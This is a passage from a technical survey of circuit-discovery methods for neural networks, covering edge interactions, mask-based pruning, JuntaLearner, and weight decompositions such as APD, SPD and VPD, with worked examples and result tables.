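*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) measures the interaction between two edges in the same way as for heads, by patching them together and separately. It distinguishes edges in series from edges in parallel because the two kinds interact for different reasons.

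Two edges are in series if one leads into the component where the other starts. Edges in series, like components on the same path, interact even in a linear network, because patching the later edge overwrites the effect of patching the earlier one. Two edges are in parallel if patching one doesn't change the signal that the other would normally carry. Parallel edges interact only if a later part of the network responds non-additively to their signals.

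The simplest parallel case is two edges that enter the same component. If patching them changes its input by d₁ and d₂, their interaction is approximately

d₁ᵀ Q d₂,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to that input. This is the edge version of the formula for a head and its bypass, with the curvature taken at one point instead of averaged.

Suppose the score is u², the input u is 3, and the two patches change u by −1 and −2. Separately they change the score by −5 and −8, and together by −9, so the interaction is −9 − (−5 − 8) = 4. The second derivative of the score is 2, so the formula also gives (−1) × 2 × (−2) = 4.

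The formula can fail when the network has thresholds. Let the score be ReLU(u − 1), with u = 2 and two patches that each lower u by 1. Either patch alone changes the score by −1, and both together also change it by −1, so the interaction is −1 − (−2) = 1. But the formula gives zero because the curvature at u = 2 is zero. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't apply at the corner of a ReLU. Their definition of the interaction still applies there, since it uses only the results of patching.

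Tan and colleagues use this analysis to motivate a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph. The network takes a transformer's graph, with activations and gradients from a task, and predicts which edges belong to the circuit. In the version they selected, edges in series are direct neighbours, while edges that enter the same component can exchange information in two steps. They trained the network on 25 small transformers with known circuits and tested it on 16 others.

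Exchanging information helped a little. The median area under the curve was 0.946 with the connections and 0.926 without them, while EAP-IG did better than both. The difference was larger when Tan and colleagues limited each predicted circuit to the size of the true one:

| Method | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with connections | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| Predictor without connections | 0.381 | 0.300 |
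| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |

Precision is the share of the selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that the method selects.

The improvement suggests that information about nearby edges is useful, but it doesn't show that the predictor has learned about interactions, because its training labels record only whether each edge is in the circuit. With one other type of graph network, the version without connections did better in validation than the version with the real ones.

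These transformers may also be a poor test case for interactions. Researchers trained them to follow programs that had first been compiled directly into transformer weights, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that interactions vanish in compiled transformers because their computations are piecewise linear. Piecewise linearity alone doesn't rule out interactions, because ReLU(u − 1) is piecewise linear and had an interaction of 1 in the example above.

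### The cost of measuring interactions

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components and with the size of the groups.

| Size of group | 10 heads | 26 heads | 144 heads | 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 325 | 10,296 | 528 million |
| 3 | 120 | 2,600 | 487,344 | 5.7 trillion |
| 4 | 210 | 14,950 | 17 million | 46 quadrillion |
| All sizes from 2 | 1,013 | 67 million | 2 × 10⁴³ | over 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ |

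The right-hand columns cover all the heads and edges of GPT-2 small. Measuring every pair of heads takes 10,440 patched runs per sentence, one for each pair and one for each head. That is feasible for a small model, but measuring every pair of edges would take hundreds of millions of runs.

To save compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a whole set of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, this takes only 27 patched runs per sentence. If the two numbers differ, some of the components interact, but the test doesn't show which ones or whether the interactions involve pairs or larger groups.

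Even when the separate effects of removing components add up to the effect of removing them together, interactions can be present and cancel. Suppose the output is (A OR B) + (C AND D) and all four components are 1. Removing them separately has effects of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 2. Removing all four together also has an effect of 2, although A and B have an interaction of 1, and C and D have an interaction of −1. Testing A with B and C with D would reveal both interactions, which tests of the other pairs would miss.

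The test also covers only one context and doesn't measure components outside the set. We can partly address this by treating all the other components as a second group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this with the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118. Removing the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52. On 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, removing every head in the model did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

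## Choosing components jointly

We can choose a circuit by comparing the effects of patching whole sets of components. This doesn't require measuring every interaction, because the effect of patching a set includes the interactions between its components. Even GPT-2 small has far too many sets of edges to try them all, so several methods use gradient descent to search for a good one.

### A mask on every edge

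Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), give the edge from each component j to each later component i a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is the output of j in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output in the altered run. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, a mask of 0 patches it, and values in between mix the two signals. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training looks for masks that minimise the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, while patching at least a chosen share of the edges.

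All the masks act in the same run, so the slope for one mask depends on the others. For example, the smooth OR of A and B is A + B − AB. If A and B are both 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered run, masks a and b give an output of a + b − ab, whose slope with respect to a is 1 − b. While B's edge is fully open, changing a has no effect. As training closes B's edge, the slope for a rises towards 1, which keeps A's edge open. EAP can lose both edges because it uses only the slopes in the intact model, where both are 0.

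A mask that settles at 0.5 wouldn't tell us whether the edge belongs to the circuit. Edge Pruning avoids most such cases by drawing each mask in three steps:

1. Add random noise to a learned number for that edge, and squash the result to between 0 and 1 with a logistic function.
2. Stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1.
3. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

For example, 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, and 0.5 stays the same. Many masks are therefore exactly 0 or 1 during training, but gradient descent can still adjust the learned numbers. At the end, a threshold sets the remaining masks to 0 or 1.

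To control the circuit's size, Bhaskar and colleagues add the penalty λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is the share of edges patched so far and t is a target that rises during training. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep s close to t. Small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, so they also give each component a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

The method needs a lot of memory. Each component receives its own mixture of signals, so the components can't share one residual stream, and the software has to store every earlier output separately.

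### Small circuits in large models

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, but not with EAP-IG. The table shows results for IOI sentences from 30 templates, with each method keeping about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
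| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

ACDC's circuit at this size did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The methods were much closer on IOI sentences from a single template and on a task of choosing "he" or "she".

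The largest test used the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B and took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs for each circuit. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True", given either an instruction or worked examples in the prompt.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
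| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The similar accuracies somewhat overstate how well the circuits match the model, because each circuit gave a different answer from the model on about one in ten expressions. The other edges still carry signals from an altered expression, so 1,041 edges are not enough on their own to evaluate an expression.

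In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges before running Edge Pruning, which reduced the time for IOI in GPT-2 small from 49 to 26 minutes. The resulting circuit was about as faithful as the one found by Edge Pruning alone, and it kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP alone dropped. But even with a low threshold, EAP can discard edges that score zero, such as the two inputs of the smooth OR.

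Learning the masks together also doesn't ensure that the circuit includes every cause. When two inputs are combined by an OR, either one is enough to reproduce the output, so the size penalty favours dropping the other. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their search with 12 random seeds, the circuits were almost equally faithful, but any two shared only about 50% to 70% of their combined edges. This suggests that some edges are interchangeable and that which ones the search keeps depends on chance.

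### Penalising what the circuit leaves behind

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, address this by also testing the rest of the network. Their method, DiscoGP, minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- Faithfulness: the negative log probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer.
- Removal: how far the predictions of everything outside the circuit are from giving every possible answer the same probability.
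- Size: the share of masks that are open.

If a circuit contains only one input of an OR, the rest of the network can still produce the answer using the other. The removal term therefore favours including both inputs.

DiscoGP puts masks on individual weights as well as on edges, and it sets whatever it removes to zero instead of patching it. Yu and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 small. These are their results for IOI, where guessing gives 50%:

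| Method | Edges kept | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

The joint version also removed 98% of the weights it could mask. Yu and colleagues conclude that ACDC misses essential components. But ACDC selects edges by patching, while this test sets the unselected edges to zero, which also removes information the model needs for any sentence. That may be why DiscoGP's circuit includes every MLP block and more early attention heads than the known IOI circuit.

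Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because patched activations can still carry information about the original input. On IOI, the original and altered signals on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. However, sentences that differ by only a name or two should produce very similar signals, and the task may depend entirely on the small remaining difference.

The removal term doesn't always reduce the network to guessing. On choices such as "themselves" or "herself", the network without the joint circuit was right only 26% of the time. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so removing the circuit seems to have reversed the model's preference instead of erasing it.

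### Noise instead of altered sentences

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, train masks without altered sentences. They replace a component's activation h with

λh + (1 − λ)ε,

where λ is a learned weight between 0 and 1, and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the component's activations over a batch of examples. Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's predictions plus a penalty on how much information the circuit retains about the full network. The components with the largest λ form the circuit. A second version applies the same idea to edges.

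On GPT-2 small, IBCircuit's edge circuits were more faithful than those of ACDC and EAP, both on IOI and on completing a range of years. When IBCircuit selected whole components instead of edges, ACDC did better on the year-range task for small circuits. IBCircuit's IOI circuits also had a higher logit difference than EAP's on GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, with 30,000 to 70,000 of its 2.2 million edges kept. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters.

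Drawing noise separately for each component resamples the components independently. This would break the cancellation in the earlier example, where P = a + n and Q = a − n, so the method might treat n as important.

### The right output from the wrong neurons

Any method that chooses components by matching the output faces a more basic objection. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show that a small part of an image classifier can reproduce the classifier's output without representing the image features that produced that output.

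Suppose a network computes b = ReLU(x), c = ReLU(1 − b) and the output b + 2c. When x = 2, b is 2, c is 0 and the output is 2. Removing c changes nothing. Removing b raises c to 1, so the output is still 2. Either neuron alone reproduces the output, so comparing outputs gives no reason to prefer b. But c was 0 in the intact network, and without b its value doesn't depend on the input.

Khakzar and colleagues looked for neurons like c in VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. For each of 1,000 images, they selected 10% of the neurons and counted how many had been off in the intact network. They designed one greedy algorithm to select as many of these originally off neurons as possible. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest activation times gradient and never removes a neuron that is off. About 69% of the neurons it selected had originally been off. This shows that such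 solutions exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary pruning finds them.

The more relevant test used an existing method that learns a continuous gate for each neuron. When all gates started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it selected had originally been off. The share was higher when the gates started at random values.

Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contributions instead. They calculate each neuron's contribution as its activation times its gradient, or with integrated gradients from a zero baseline, and keep the highest-scoring neurons across all layers. Both formulas multiply by the activation, so a neuron that is off always scores zero. Finding no such neurons in these pathways therefore isn't evidence that the method works.

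A better test generates an image that maximises the classifier's response when only the selected neurons are available. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced an image containing the figs. The pruned pathway whose gates started at 1 also produced an image related to the photograph, but most pruned pathways did not. Khakzar and colleagues also prove that the pathways chosen by contribution are linear close to the given image, and they use the gradient to show which parts of the image each pathway responds to.

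The objection is weaker for the transformer methods. Khakzar and colleagues fit a separate mask to each image, whereas Edge Pruning fits one mask to many pairs of sentences. In the example, c alone outputs 2 for every input, so it fails on x = 3, where the full network outputs 3. Patching also keeps activations closer to their usual values than setting them to zero does.

Bhaskar and colleagues also removed edges one at a time from the full model and from four of their circuits. This test would expose the problem in the example, where removing c has no effect on the full network but destroys the output of a circuit that contains only c. In all four circuits, the edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. Other edges mattered only in the circuit, but their effects were much smaller.

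The objection still partly applies because transformers have backup heads, which, like c, contribute more when other heads are missing. Backup heads also respond to the names in the sentence, which c does not, so a circuit that used them instead of the name movers could remain accurate across many examples.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), search in both directions to find the edges that a search in one direction misses. They use "completeness" to mean that a circuit contains every important cause, not that contributions add up. They describe the edges entering a component as an AND, OR or ADDER gate, where an ADDER sums its inputs.

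In the noising search, the circuit keeps its activations from the original sentence, everything else takes activations from an altered sentence, and the output should stay at its original value. The denoising search swaps the two sentences. The table shows how many of a gate's two edges each search finds, according to Chen and colleagues.

| Gate | Noising with EAP | Noising with ACDC or masks | Denoising with EAP | Denoising with ACDC or masks |
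|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ADDER | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND. Finding all the edges requires taking the union of the two circuits.

Chen and colleagues also use the two circuits to label the gates. Edges found only by noising belong to ANDs, edges found only by denoising belong to ORs, and edges found by both belong to ADDERs. This works only if the circuits are about the same size, so Chen and colleagues give both roughly the same number of edges. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out, and these would look like AND edges.

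The table also implies that the rule, on its own, would mislabel one edge of an OR gate when the search uses masks. Noising finds one of the gate's two edges and denoising finds both, so one edge appears in both circuits. The rule would label that edge ADDER and the other OR. It separates the gates cleanly only when noising misses OR gates entirely and denoising misses AND gates entirely, as with EAP.

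To test the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single edge is close to the tests that produced the labels, so the results from removing two edges are stronger evidence. They also report that OR gates usually join backup paths with the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that are all necessary.

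### Holding backups still

Another way to deal with backups is to stop them from responding. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, do this with witnesses, which are components downstream of the patched ones that they pin to their values in the starting run. Let Y(M, W) be the score when the patched components have the values M and the witnesses have the values W. The noising effect with witnesses is

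Y(original M, original W) − Y(altered M, original W).

The idea comes from the philosophy of causation. In a variant of the earlier bottle example, Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's, so his never hits the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, when each group of heads is scored alone, the backup name movers have an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. When the groups are scored with witnesses, the primary name movers have the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

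Pinning helps in some cases and is misleading in others. In each row of the table, A is 1 in the original run and we patch it to 0.

| Case | Effect of patching A | Effect with downstream components pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Backup: B = 1 − A, output A + B | 0 | 1 |
| Side by side: output A OR B, with B = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain: B = A, output B | 1 | 0 |

In the backup case, pinning B at 0 reveals A's effect. When A and B are in parallel, pinning B at 1 makes no difference, because B isn't downstream of A and would stay at 1 anyway. In the chain, pinning B blocks A's only path to the output.

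The choice of witnesses, the heads that are pinned, changes which effect is measured. Pinning none gives ordinary noising, while pinning every downstream head ignores any influence that passes through those heads. Researchers rarely know in advance which heads to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over random sets of witnesses. The result then depends on how often each head appears in those sets.

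### Learning which sets to patch

Averaging over sets of patched heads and sets of witnesses would take too many runs in a large model. The method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, JuntaLearner, instead learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every attention head a score of zero and choose a large set size k.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the k highest heads. Draw several sets in this way.
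3. For each set, pick a fixed share of the downstream heads at random as witnesses. This share can be zero.
4. Patch the set, pin the witnesses and measure the average drop in the logit difference.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient ascent so that sets with larger drops become more likely.
6. Reduce k when the leading heads settle or the steps for that size run out, and continue.

The default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

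Patching a large set of components together can reveal effects that no single patch reveals. In the earlier example, the output is 1 if A and B are both 1 or C and D are both 1. Four of the six possible pairs contain one of A and B and one of C and D, and removing any of these four changes the output to 0. Patching smaller sets then helps distinguish the components that matter from those that happened to be in the same set.

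The final scores would rank heads poorly because Adam, the algorithm that updates the scores, scales each head's updates by the recent size of its gradients. The score of a head with consistently tiny gradients can therefore move as far as that of a head with consistently large ones. JuntaLearner instead ranks heads by the sum of their gradients over the whole run. It rescales each step so that the large early sets don't dominate, and it limits any one step to three times a head's typical gradient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that these engineering choices don't follow from their definition of the effect.

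The ranking gives circuits of every size, since the top n heads form an n-head circuit.

### Kill, net and circuit recognition

JuntaLearner looks for heads whose removal destroys the behaviour, which faithfulness doesn't measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore introduce two other measures. Kill is the drop from patching the circuit divided by the drop from patching every head. Net subtracts the damage to other tasks:

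net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model, −0.5 with every head patched and 0.5 with the circuit patched. Patching the circuit then causes 3 of the 4 points of drop caused by patching every head, so kill is 3/4 = 0.75. Suppose patching the same circuit gives kill values of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The negative value counts as zero, so that an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. The average damage is therefore 0.1, and net is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65.

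The circuit recognition score averages any of these measures over circuit sizes, after capping each value at 1. It spaces the sizes logarithmically, so going from one head to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. For circuits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 heads with kill values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, the score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.625. A method scores well if its smallest circuits already have a large effect.

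Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and tracking which object is in which box. One comparison method, Matryoshka Attribution (Arora et al., 2026), learns a ranking by patching everything outside the circuit, whereas JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself. The other comparison methods rank heads by signed scores, which usually worked better than ignoring the sign. The table shows average recognition scores over the 15 combinations of model and task, along with the lowest net score.

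| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

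The tuned version uses the best of dozens of settings for each task and measure, so the version with one setting per model is a fairer comparison. That version clearly beats EAP-IG on all three measures. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because it often selects the same heads for different tasks.

JuntaLearner with one setting per model scored higher than Matryoshka Attribution on kill in 12 of the 15 combinations and on net in 13, but Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on faithfulness in eight. We would expect this from how the two methods are trained. In terms of the gates Chen and colleagues describe, patching the circuit rewards finding both inputs of an OR but only one input of an AND, while patching everything else does the opposite.

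The table provides little evidence that scoring sets improves on patching heads one at a time. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner's average lead over single-head patching is 0.01 or less on every measure, though it did better than all the comparison methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider the benefit of starting with large sets the clearest sign that sets matter, but this evidence is also weak. They estimate that starting with large sets improves all three measures on all three models compared with training on single heads throughout, though each estimated improvement is smaller than its standard deviation.

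JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models, because its number of runs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it took two to eight times as long as patching every head. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so they don't show how well the method would choose among MLP blocks or edges.

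The table also provides little evidence about witnesses, since none of the three default settings pins any. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three estimated scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because many important heads, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, act mainly through later heads, and pinning the later heads blocks their effect. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning raised the estimated net score but lowered kill and faithfulness, and the settings with the highest net scores on all five tasks used witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-1.7B may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they haven't tested this.

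## Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's trained weights into components. The masks in the previous section select from heads, neurons and edges that the architecture already defines, and selecting whole heads cannot isolate a mechanism that uses parts of several. Transcoders define new components, but they replace an MLP block with a wider function, which may reach the same result in a different way.

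One way to split a network is to treat all its weights as one long vector and look for vectors of the same length that add up to it. Each of these vectors, called a component, can include weights from any number of neurons, heads and layers. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, a single component could contain all of them. Setting this component to zero should leave the output unchanged on text that doesn't use the fact. Any combination of components is also a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

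Braun and colleagues have three aims:

- The components sum to the trained weights.
- On any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The first aim is easy to meet on its own, for example by making each neuron's weights a component. The other two come from the principle that the shortest description of something is the best.

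### A matrix as a sum of rank-one parts

The simplest component of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ. It measures the input along the direction v and writes the result along the direction u. Here is a small matrix split into two such parts, with semicolons between rows:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1].

The first part reads the sum of the two inputs and writes twice that sum to both outputs. The second part reads their difference and writes it to the first output and its negative to the second. Suppose every input vector to this matrix is a multiple of either (1, 1) or (1, −1).

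| Input | First part | Second part | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

Each input needs only one part. We could also split the matrix into its columns, [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]. These parts are rank-one and have the same sum, but every input needs both. The better split therefore depends on the data as well as the matrix. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own part.

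### Choosing components by their slopes

The method of Braun and colleagues, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), repeats the following steps during training:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs. Estimate how much each component matters for each output from the slope of the output with respect to the weights.
2. Keep the components with the highest estimates and set the rest to zero.
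3. Adjust the components to reduce three penalties: the difference between their sum and the trained weights, the difference between the reduced network's output and the original output, and the complexity of the components that were active.

The complexity penalty acts on the singular values of each weight matrix in a component, which favours low-rank components that use few layers. In some experiments, APD also matches the original network's hidden activations, because components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

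APD treats a component as unnecessary on an input if its estimate falls below the cutoff. The estimate relies on local linearity, so it can fail in the same way as attribution patching. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more non-linear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors. However, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so the method would need a lot of memory on a large model.

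### Testing components by random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, introduced SPD, a method that uses less compute. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts called subcomponents, which can later be grouped into larger components. It replaces the slopes with a second neural network that learns to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input.

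SPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the test may remove the subcomponent completely, partly or not at all. Training penalises any change this makes to the output, as well as the total importance. It also pushes the sum of the subcomponents towards the trained weights. A subcomponent is unnecessary on an input if its importance is 0.

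In one toy network, each subcomponent of the input matrices mattered for a single feature, while all 50 subcomponents of the output matrices mattered for every feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets those 50 as one larger component.

### Removal in any combination

SPD's masks impose a stricter requirement than APD's test. APD removes all the supposedly unnecessary components together, whereas SPD requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of them we remove. If this holds exactly for an input, those components have no separate effects on the output and no interactions with one another. SPD therefore trains for independence, which most earlier methods assume. But the requirement does not constrain interactions among the components that the input needs.

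*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what could go wrong if we test components only by removing all the unnecessary ones at once. For each training input, we invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that input and call it unnecessary on all others. We then add one more component, which we call unnecessary on every input, to make the sum equal the trained weights. These components would pass the test, but they are only a lookup table. Leaving some of the other inputs' components switched on would usually change the output and expose the problem.

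The requirement also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for input x₁ and another is enough for x₂, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

Redundant causes remain a problem. If the output is A OR B, the penalty on importance favours marking only one input as important, so the result can leave out the other, as ACDC's circuits do.

### Random and adversarial removal

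Suppose the correct output is 5, and two subcomponents with an importance of 0 add 4a and −4b, where a and b are their masks. The two errors cancel until we remove only one of the subcomponents:

| Removed | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The error is 4(a − b), so removing both at once would never reveal the problem, but random masks usually would because a rarely equals b. However, random masks can badly underestimate the worst case when there are many small errors. With 100 such pairs, each able to change the output by up to 0.1, the errors from random masks mostly cancel and typically total about 0.4. If we choose which member of each pair to remove so that all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 10.

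Bushnaq and colleagues found this weakness in decompositions trained only on random masks. An adversarial search that changed only supposedly unnecessary subcomponents could find masks that made the network's predictions worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds such a search to training. The search adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible, while the decomposition learns to limit that damage.

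VPD judges importance in the same way as SPD, with a learned predictor, and its training loss has five terms:

- the change in output under adversarial masks
- the change in output under random masks
- the total importance of all subcomponents
- an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important often
- the size of the remainder, which is the difference between the trained weights and the sum of the subcomponents

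The extra penalty discourages one rank-one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs on different inputs. For a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s). Ignoring the constant factor, one subcomponent that is important at eight positions has a penalty of about 25.4, while two that are each important at four have a combined penalty of about 18.6. Total importance is the same in both cases, so without this penalty VPD would not favor separating the two jobs.

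VPD keeps the remainder as its own component, so the components add up exactly to the trained weights. Error terms play a similar role in attribution graphs, but VPD always treats the remainder as unnecessary and lets the adversarial search remove it.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left the embedding matrices whole. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents still had an average importance above one in a million. An average of 205 were important at each token position.

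They measured the model's prediction error, or loss, with different masks. They also report how much of the original training a model would need to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents used, without the remainder | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
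| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The reduced model still writes similar text, but the last column shows that the omitted parts account for much of what the original model learned late in training.

Longer adversarial searches do far more damage. The next table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is about 0.24 for random masks.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
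|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Assigning the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing the wrong combination of subcomponents that VPD marks as unnecessary can therefore still ruin the predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network in superposition may contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. This noise normally cancels, like the 100 pairs in the example, but a search can selectively remove the parts that push in one direction. They make the search use the same masks for all 128 texts in the evaluation batch to keep it from exploiting noise in individual texts. The damage at 160 steps is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one text. They say they don't know how much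 robustness is enough, but expect that better training could achieve substantially more. In the meantime, they suggest asking whether a decomposition withstands the removals that researchers would want to make.

### Comparison with transcoders

When transcoders have more features, they often split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents and counted those that were active at least once per million tokens. This number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to capacity. They also matched features between small and large versions of each method, and found that 57% of the features in small transcoders trained on one layer each had more than one match in the large version, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents.

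VPD doesn't find the same subcomponents each time, even though their number is stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained it with different random seeds, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations scored 0.81, and cross-layer ones scored 0.61. Transcoders trained on the final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44 and 0.35. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms.

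They also replaced all four MLP blocks and compared how much the loss increased. At a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, under each of three ways of counting them. But this comparison favours VPD, because it is trained on the model's output and the transcoders are trained on each layer's activations.

The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. In these tests, transcoders received either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for the best result where the training and test conditions match.

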